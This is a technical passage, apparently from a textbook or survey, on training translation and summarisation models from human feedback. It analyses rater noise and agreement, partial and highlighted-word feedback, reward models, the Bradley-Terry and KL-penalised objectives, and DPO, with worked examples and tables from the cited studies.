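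To simulate variance, they needed to know how much real raters differ. They used a data set in which several crowd workers had rated each of 7,200 translated sentences against a reference. Taking the average rating of a sentence as the truth, they fitted two straight lines to the standard deviation of individual ratings around it, on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

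Crowd workers mostly agree about very bad and very good translations, but in the middle of the scale their ratings have a standard deviation of about 33, so a translation with an average rating of 50 can easily get a 20 from one person and an 80 from another. The simulated rating is a random draw from a normal distribution around the true score, $s' \sim \mathcal{N}(s, \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2)$, where $\lambda = 1$ reproduces the variance of the crowd workers' ratings.

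The formula $s' = s^{\rho}$ simulates skewed ratings, with $\rho > 1$ for a harsh rater and $\rho < 1$ for a generous one.

Coarse ratings did little harm. With six or more rating levels, the model gained as much as with exact scores, and even with two levels it gained at least one BLEU point per sentence. Variance in the ratings did the most harm. About 20% of the crowd workers' variance did not reduce the model's gain, but the full amount reduced it by about 30%. With most of the skewed raters, the model kept at least 90% of its gain, though the harshest raters ($\rho = 4$) reduced it by up to 35%.

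#### Why random errors and biases differ

If a rating contains a random error $\varepsilon$ that averages zero for every output, the average policy gradient stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r + \varepsilon)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The error only makes each estimate less precise. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the variance of the estimate for A's logit was 0.0134 with a good baseline. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 would add 0.09 × 0.24 = 0.0216 to that variance, so the learner would need about 2.6 times as many scores for the same precision.

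For a fixed number of ratings, it is better to rate more outputs once each than to average several people's ratings of each output, provided the rating errors are random. In this example, three ratings of one output give a variance of 0.0206, while one rating each for three separately sampled outputs gives 0.0117. Repeated ratings are still necessary to find out which raters are unreliable.

Skew is different because it changes what the learner optimises. The simulated skew preserves the ranking of translations but changes the gaps between their scores. A harsh rater with $\rho = 4$ turns scores of 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.008 and 0.026, so the learner gets most of its reward from the few translations that were already very good. A generous rater with $\rho = 0.25$ turns them into 0.74 and 0.80, which preserves more of the difference. This may be why harsh raters did more harm, and why the largest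 loss was on Chinese-to-English, where the model started with lower scores.

Real raters can also have biases that reverse the order of better and worse translations. A rater might consistently overrate fluent translations that get the meaning wrong, and collecting more of that person's ratings would only reinforce the preference in the model. The simulation by Nguyen and colleagues leaves out such biases. They acknowledge that its random errors depend only on the true score, while real errors probably also depend on the sentence.

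Researchers have described the results in opposite ways. Nguyen and colleagues call their algorithm robust to high-variance feedback, but Kreutzer and colleagues, in their 2020 overview of offline learning, cite the same simulation as an example of how badly translation systems handle human-level noise. On German-to-English, a 30% loss would reduce the gain from 2.8 points to about 2, a substantial drop, but training on such ratings would still be worthwhile.

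### How closely do raters agree?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured the noise in real ratings in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, after an attempt to learn from online shoppers' star ratings had failed. They asked whether people give more reliable feedback when scoring one translation or choosing between two.

They translated German TED talks into English with two models and selected 400 pairs of translations similar in length but very different in quality according to an automatic metric. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Fourteen compared the pairs and could state no preference. Nobody saw a reference translation. The researchers showed a quarter of the material twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves.

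They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that would occur by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Perfect agreement gives 1, and ratings unrelated to the item give about 0.

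Suppose one rater gives four translations 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars, and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two ratings of each translation differ by 1, so $D_o = 1$. The average squared difference among all eight ratings is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71, even though both raters rank the translations identically. Subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by their standard deviation would raise alpha to 1. This removes differences in strictness, but it doesn't work for choices between two translations.

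In the table, two rows for each task show results after the researchers kept only the most self-consistent raters or dropped the items on which raters disagreed most.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Average agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised, 8 of 16 raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Five-point, standardised, without disputed items | 0.32 | 0.38 |
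| Pairs | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairs, 5 of 14 raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pairs, without disputed items | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Without filtering or standardisation, five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons were about equally reliable, and agreement between raters was low for both. Standardising the five-point ratings made them significantly more reliable. Individual raters were more consistent on pairwise comparisons, but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

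When scoring single translations, raters struggled to weigh one type of error against another, or to score a long sentence with one serious mistake. When comparing pairs, they had trouble with translations that were similar or equally bad. For instance, they disagreed about two versions of a sentence about a man named Heinrich that differed mainly in small errors, but they all chose "multicellular communities" over "multi-tent communities".

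#### Are pairs harder to judge?

The 2018 data do not refute many researchers' assumption that comparing two things is easier than scoring one. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues write that this assumption "turned out to be false" for machine translation, citing the agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairs.

Both figures come from selected raters. The researchers set a stricter self-agreement cut-off for pairs, 0.66 instead of 0.49, and kept only five people. When they dropped disputed items instead of raters, agreement was slightly higher for pairs (0.35) than for single ratings (0.32). The overview attributes the 0.39 to filtering items, but in the 2018 paper it comes from filtering raters. Agreement is also an indirect measure of ease. When asked directly, the raters found pairs slightly easier, with an average score of 5.69 compared with 4.8 for single ratings, on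 a scale where 10 meant very easy.

However, the study doesn't show that pairs are better either. The researchers chose pairs that differed greatly in quality, which should have favoured comparison, yet agreement on the full set was no higher than for ratings. Two samples from a single model would often be more alike and harder to compare. A comparison also gives only one judgement for two translations read, whereas rating both shows whether they are both good or both bad.

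#### Professional translators

The low agreement was not simply due to the use of students. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators evaluate news translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two side by side, or just choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, and the researchers converted every result into a preference or a tie before computing alpha.

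| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing between two translations was barely more reliable than marking errors in one, although Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less. Agreement rose clearly only when translators did both, and only for German. The researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made the comparisons hard. But low agreement is common in this field. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) gives a typical kappa, a related measure, of about 0.3 for pairwise rankings.

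### When disagreement is not an error

Researchers who train chat models on human preferences have the same problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies, are noisy. This is not a count of confirmed mistakes, but it helps to show what such a rate would mean. If annotators (the people who label the data) reversed their choices at random with probability $\rho$, and a share $q$ of them really preferred reply A, the share of labels in favour of A would be

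$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\rho)\,\big(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With $\rho = 0.39$, a true preference of 80% would appear as 57%. The better reply would still win on average, but measuring a small preference with the same precision would take about 20 times as many comparisons.

Such a calculation treats disagreement as random error, which is often wrong. The same paper notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that annotators may disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they hold different values, and objects to training that reduces several acceptable answers to one target. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no preference until asked to choose. Collecting more labels from them would make the average more precise, but it still would not represent a preference that anyone held.

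Some methods therefore try to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree. For example, two annotators may agree that reply A is good and reply B is worse, but one calls B "normal" and the other calls it "bad". The model learns from both labels. Graded labels also limit the damage from mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that an error in a binary label always reverses the preference, while an error in a graded label can be smaller.

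*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses the estimates in training. This resembles the 2018 rater filter but doesn't require discarding half of the raters. The paper reports better results on two data sets. One of them lacks annotator identities, so the method had to use the order of the annotations instead. The paper also suggests that larger models may be less affected by noise but do not resolve systematic conflicts between annotators. If reliability means agreement with other annotators, though, the method could give little weight to a careful person with an unusual but reasonable view.

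### Feedback on parts of an output

With better scores for whole outputs, the learner must still infer which words were responsible. Raters can supply some of this information by judging unfinished translations or pointing to particular words.

#### Scoring a translation while the model writes it

Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation*, designed a system that asks for a score whenever it is unusually uncertain about an unfinished translation. It measures uncertainty by entropy. Let $\bar{H}_t$ be the average entropy over the first $t$ words, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ the running average of this quantity up to the previous word. The system requests a score if

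$$\bar{H}_t - \gamma_{t-1} \ge \epsilon\, \gamma_{t-1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.75$, the system asks the rater for a score when its uncertainty is at least 75% above the running average $\gamma$. It also asks after the first word, because $\gamma$ starts at zero, and at the end of the sentence. After each score, it updates the translation model and a critic. If the score is at least 0.8, it keeps the words so far and continues from them, so the rater doesn't have to approve the same beginning again.

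Lam and colleagues compared scoring partial translations with giving one score per complete translation. They adapted a French-to-English model from parliamentary text to news, using each of 9,216 news sentences once. They simulated the rater by comparing each partial translation with the same number of words from the reference translation. The starting model scored 24.77 BLEU. Training with one score per complete translation brought it to 25.32, while training with scores for partial translations brought it to 26.95.

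The partial scores took about five requests per sentence, or some 46,000 in total, so the comparison does not show that five partial scores are more useful than five scores for complete translations. Asking less often seems to reduce translation quality only slightly. When Lam and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.75, requests fell from 16 to 5 per sentence, while BLEU on the validation set fell from 25.54 to 25.07.

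People may struggle to give such scores, because it is hard to judge a single word without knowing what will follow. In one of the paper's examples, the model began a sentence with "in", and the simulated rater scored that word 0 because the reference began with "at". But the sentence mentions December 2001, so a good translation could have begun "In December 2001".

#### Highlighting the correct words

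Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed letting users highlight a correct part of a finished translation. Training then raises the probability of those words only:

$$L = \sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, x)$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the model's translation and $w_t$ is 1 for highlighted words and 0 for all others. The other words remain in the context $\tilde{y}_{<t}$, but the model does not learn to repeat them.

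No data set with such highlights existed, so Petrushkov and colleagues simulated them by marking the longest sequence of words the translation shared with a reference. If the model wrote "The crisis is above all" and the reference was "The crisis is over", the highlight would be "The crisis is". They adapted a German-to-English model to news and an English-to-Spanish model to online shopping. The table gives BLEU scores.

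| Training in the new domain | German–English | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Self-training, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best result with one weight per sentence | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlights | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Highlights, half of the correct words missed | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| Highlights, a quarter of the marked words wrong | 31.5 | 37.2 |
| Highlights, half of the marked words wrong | 30.9 | 35.6 |

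Self-training alone produced almost half of the gain seen with highlights. The rest, 0.9 points for German and 3.2 for Spanish, is a fairer estimate of what the highlights contributed. Highlights also did better than sentence-level weights, but those weights were never negative, and subtracting a baseline might have made them more effective.

Failing to highlight a correct word did much less harm than highlighting a wrong one. The model can learn a missed word from another sentence, but a wrong highlight teaches it a mistake. So the interface should encourage users to highlight only the words they are sure about. The experiments relied on highlights for 800,000 German and 1.5 million English sentences, far more than paid annotators could provide.

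#### Marking errors or correcting them

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, tested this kind of feedback with people. Ten native German speakers with advanced English, most of them translation students, worked on English-to-German translations of TED talks. Each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for 100 more.

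Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and required 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character instead of 0.03. The paper's conclusion that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort is therefore exaggerated. Given a choice, the annotators marked 62% of the sentences, although 60% of the annotators said they generally preferred correcting. Marks cannot show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong, and annotators often chose to correct sentences with these problems.

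Marking was faster than correcting but less reliable. Agreement between annotators, measured on the share of words each one marked or changed, had an alpha of 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. Annotators also agreed with themselves less when marking, at 0.52 compared with 0.82. But they left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking, whereas they changed something in almost every sentence when correcting. They often rewrote translations that were already fine, and sometimes overlooked a wrong meaning in a fluent sentence.

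To train on marks, the researchers used Petrushkov and colleagues' formula but weighted correct words at 0.5 and marked words at −0.5, so the model also learned to avoid its errors. They trained on about 1,040 sentences of each type.

| Training data | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Corrections, one fifth of the sentences | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks, wrong words ignored | 24.4 | 44.0 |
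| Marks, wrong words penalised | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Marks were about as useful for training as corrections of the same number of sentences. Collecting all of the marks would take roughly as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections, and when the two were compared at those amounts, the model trained on marks scored higher on BLEU and the same on METEOR. Low agreement between annotators evidently did not prevent the model from learning.

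The effect of the marks' position is less clear. Random marks did worse than real ones, but reducing the real marks to a single weight per sentence lost only 0.1 BLEU and 0.4 METEOR points. This result is only suggestive because the paper's formula for the weight is puzzling. As printed, it gives more weight to translations with more errors. If the result is correct, most of the benefit came from knowing how good each sentence was.

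The human evaluation was also inconclusive. Three raters compared 120 translations from each trained model with the starting model's. They preferred the model trained on marks in 43% of cases and the starting model in 36%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. For the model trained on corrections, the figures were 49% and 35%.

#### Making marks more consistent

Showing annotators two translations side by side may improve their marks. Song and colleagues checked how often a translator annotating two translations of the same text marked the same words both times when an error occurred in both. For Chinese-to-English, translators did so in 27% of cases when they saw one translation at a time and in 67% when they saw both together. For English-to-German, the share rose from 45% to 79%.

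Some of this increase is unsurprising, since annotators can easily mark the same error twice when both copies are on the screen. But consistency also rose for translations they had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German, so comparing translations may have helped them apply the same standards throughout. Song and colleagues collected the marks to evaluate translation systems and suggest using them to train automatic metrics. They did not test whether a translation model would learn more from these marks.

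## Why train a reward model instead of using the ratings directly?

Even reliable ratings are scarce. Kreutzer and colleagues collected judgements of 800 translations for their 2018 comparison of ratings and pairwise choices, whereas their simulations a year earlier had used over 700,000 scores. A rating also applies only to the output that the person read, and as training changes the translation model, it produces new outputs that nobody has rated.

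A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict people's judgements. It takes an input and an output and returns a score, so it can score as many new outputs as training requires. But some of its scores are wrong, and the model being trained learns from those too.

A reward model predicts people's opinions of finished outputs, and those opinions shouldn't depend on which model wrote the outputs. Developers can therefore train a reward model before reinforcement learning begins and then leave it fixed. A critic's target, by contrast, changes as the model trains.

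### Fitting ratings and fitting choices

If people give numerical ratings, training a reward model is ordinary regression. Let $r_i$ be the rating of output $y_i$ for input $x_i$, and $\hat{r}_\psi$ the reward model's prediction, with parameters $\psi$. Training minimises the mean squared error over $n$ rated outputs:

$$L^{\mathrm{MSE}}(\psi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(r_i - \hat{r}_\psi(x_i, y_i)\big)^2$$

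Choices between two outputs need a different loss, because nobody has given either output a number. The usual solution is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one output to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}_\psi(x, y_1)}}{e^{\hat{r}_\psi(x, y_1)} + e^{\hat{r}_\psi(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\psi(x, y_1) - \hat{r}_\psi(x, y_2)\big)$$

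Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each output, and a difference of 1.39 means that 80% of choices favour the better one. Training maximises the probability of the choices people made. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L^{\mathrm{BT}}(\psi) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\psi(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\psi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Pairs that the reward model gets wrong have the most influence on its training. When the model assigns a 10% probability to the rater's choice, the gradient pushing the two scores apart is nine times as large as when it assigns 90%.

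When a reward model is trained on choices between outputs, adding the same amount to the scores of all outputs for an input does not change the loss. The model can therefore rank translations of one sentence without learning whether any of them is good.

### Training on 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues used their 2018 judgements to adapt a German-to-English model to TED talks. The model had been trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs and scored 27.0 BLEU on the talks before adaptation. In the direct approach, they raised the probability of each rated translation in proportion to its average rating. In the other, they trained a small neural network as a reward model and used its scores to train the translation model.

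The reward model could have overfit to so few judgements, so its training data also included 90,000 translations of general text, scored by sentence-level BLEU. Four out of five training batches came from this added data. During reinforcement learning, the translation model sampled five translations of each sentence, which the reward model could score without further human ratings. The sampling temperature was set to 0.5 to keep the translations similar to those the reward model had trained on.

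The table gives BLEU scores on TED talks. In the simulated column, comparisons with references took the place of the raters.

| Training signal | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Scores of 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Unlimited direct scores | 32.5 | – |

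Learning directly from the 800 translations gained half a point, whether the scores came from people or from references, so noise in the human ratings was not the main obstacle. Kreutzer and colleagues think both versions overfitted to the small log. The reward model trained on ratings doubled the gain to 1.1 points, still only a fifth of what unlimited scores achieved.

The reward models' scores correlated only weakly with TER, which counts errors, on 1,314 held-out translations. The rank correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on human ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on pairs, where −1 would be perfect agreement. TER also depends on a single reference, so even a model that reproduced the raters' opinions exactly would probably fall well short of −1. Weak scores can still help if their errors are mostly random, because random errors average out over many samples, as they do with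 human ratings.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the human judgements. The auxiliary data contained over a hundred times as many translations, scored against references, and the paper reports no run with a reward model trained on that data alone. Replacing the human ratings with simulated ones made almost no difference, which is what one would expect if the auxiliary data produced most of the gain, or if the human ratings were good.

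Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings are more useful than pairwise choices for training a reward model. That seems too strong, because the pairwise model learned from 400 distinct pairs, while the ratings model had 800 rated translations. The pairwise model's simulated targets were also weak, because they came from putting two BLEU scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gave a translation scoring 0.5 only a 55% chance of beating one scoring 0.3. If the targets for the auxiliary pairs were computed the same way, most of the pairwise model's training targets were close to 50%.

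In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues still recommended learning a reward model first, which they considered the simpler problem. They added that nobody had yet measured how much bias a reward model introduces or how much noise it removes.

### Reward models for summaries

Summarisation researchers had a strong reason to replace ROUGE, their usual reward, because it matched human ratings poorly. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation between ROUGE-2 and the ratings was only 0.26, and people judged fewer than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores to be good. A reward model trained on the same kind of ratings reached a correlation of 0.51 on held-out summaries without using a reference summary. It represented the texts with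 BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, which may be why so few ratings were enough.

Training the same summarisation system with the learned reward instead of ROUGE lowered its ROUGE score but raised its average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. This test used only 20 articles and three raters, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The pairwise loss gave a higher rank correlation than regression in all six architectures that Böhm and colleagues tried, the opposite of the 2018 result for translation. However, they derived the preferences from ratings instead of asking people to compare summaries. Five rated summaries of an article yield up to ten pairs, and pairing summaries of the same article also removes differences between articles. A developer can therefore collect ratings and still train on pairs.

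#### Choosing the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People saw four outputs for the same input and chose the best. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices with a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry loss, then used PPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores.

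One of their experiments tested how well a reward model replaces the real reward. A sentiment classifier simulated the human rater, so they could also use its scores directly as the reward. Training took two million sampled texts. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices was nearly as effective as the classifier itself. The simulated choices contained no mistakes, though, so the experiment shows what is possible with clean feedback.

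Five thousand choices by real people were enough to change the style of short story continuations. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases when judging for positive text and 86% when judging for vivid description. Collecting up to 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

The results for summaries were less convincing because the model had mostly learned to copy. With 60,000 human labels, its summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but it took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers also slightly preferred a summary made of the source's first three sentences.

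Copying does keep a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries by each model from each of two data sets. The copying model produced 26 and 29 accurate summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on reference summaries. They suspect that labellers checked for copying because it is quicker than checking the facts. If so, the reward model learned what the labellers did, and the mistake was that the labellers rewarded copying instead of accuracy.

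The reward model also had to score outputs increasingly unlike those in its training data. Regularly retraining it on labels for the current model's summaries, instead of training it once on labels for the original model's, produced summaries that labellers preferred in about 65% of comparisons on both data sets. Retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks. It also complicated the software and made careless labelling harder to notice in time.

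#### Better labels and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The final data set had 64,832 comparisons, each comparing two summaries of the same Reddit post.

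People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. They still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time after an adjustment for their greater length. The work was expensive. It took thousands of hours of labelling, and the final training of the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether the same effort spent on writing good summaries would have helped as much.

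The reward models also worked on news summaries, which were not in the training data. The larger one agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models but only about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from the feedback model. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of the pairs from the feedback model. A metric that looks acceptable on ordinary outputs can therefore become useless once training has improved them.

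Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. A larger model can therefore make up for some missing labels. But the reward models were still biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

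#### Why both teams asked for comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues say that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores in early experiments, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tasks. Showing people four outputs at once also lets them read the input once and make several judgements. Stiennon and colleagues cite earlier work on evaluating dialogue.

Kreutzer and colleagues' 2020 overview objects that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences without evaluating their reliability, which is not quite fair because both papers report how often labellers agreed. But neither published a test of pairwise preferences against ratings, so the summarisation results show that preferences work without establishing that they work better than ratings.

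### Staying close to the original model

The reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data, so Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. For an input $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

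The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to outputs that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence reduces the reward. In practice, developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled output. The penalty also keeps outputs varied. In the style tasks, it had to keep the text coherent as well, because labellers judged only the style.

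This objective has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

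The first term of $J$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C had rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows their original probabilities and the optimal ones for different penalties.

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL |
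|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, B's advantage of 0.3 over A multiplies its odds by $e^3$, or about 20. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only 1.8.

A weaker penalty looks better as long as the rewards are correct. Suppose instead that the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 1.0. At $\beta = 0.5$, C's probability rises to 0.19 and the true expected reward is 0.54, almost the same as at the start. At $\beta = 0.1$, C's probability rises to 0.69 and the true expected reward falls to 0.31. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar fall in quality when they optimised their models too strongly.

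The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, which the pairwise loss and the training data determine only indirectly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In some experiments they also adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Training may stop short of the optimum. In the sentiment experiment, where they could estimate the best possible reward, the policy's reward was still significantly below it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

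### Learning from preferences without a separate reward model

The formula for $\pi^*$ also makes it possible to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over all possible outputs. But it is the same for every output to a given input, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. The result is a loss for the language model itself, known as DPO:

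$$L^{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The toy example shows that the difference in rewards can be recovered from the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46 and A's falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Putting these numbers into the bracket gives about 0.3, which is the difference between A's and B's rewards.

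DPO needs no critic and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO gives up the main benefit of a reward model, which is the ability to score new outputs. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes that a reward model's scores can be reused across newly generated candidates, while DPO avoids the variance and engineering of online reinforcement learning. DPO also needs two outputs for the same input. A log with a single star rating per translation contains no such pairs, so standard DPO can't use it.

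Researchers still disagree about which approach gives better models. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which carefully tuned PPO with a reward model could outperform DPO. Tuning takes time and computation, so DPO may still be the better choice for a small team.

Another survey, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), reports that DPO is prone to length bias and to overfitting on noisy labels, and attributes this partly to the lack of a reward model with bounded scores. That explanation is doubtful, because reward models like those of Ziegler and Stiennon end in a linear layer, whose output has no bounds. A simpler explanation is that the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities widens. If the label is wrong, repeated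 training can push the better output's probability towards zero.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues, with proofs, that DPO and similar losses regularise the model poorly because of how they are derived. It proposes a loss that does not define a reward in terms of the policy.

Recent textbooks treat reward models and direct methods as alternatives with a common weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO still has an implicit reward model and inherits the gaps and biases of its preference data, and does not claim that direct methods have made reward models obsolete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that either approach can push a model towards outputs that the preference data did not cover.

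### Learned quality metrics in translation

Translation researchers already had large collections of human judgements, because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses them to evaluate systems. Metrics trained on these judgements are now commonly used as rewards, and COMET is one of the best known. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET encodes the source, the translation and a reference as vectors and predicts a human score from them.

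Some metrics score translations without a reference, which is called quality estimation. *COMET-poly* (2025) defines this task as using only the source and the translation to predict the score from 0 to 100 that an annotator would give. This is the same regression problem as in the 2018 study, except that the training data now comes from years of WMT evaluations.

In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used quality estimation to train a translation model directly. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) compared BLEU, COMET and a reference-free version of COMET as rewards.

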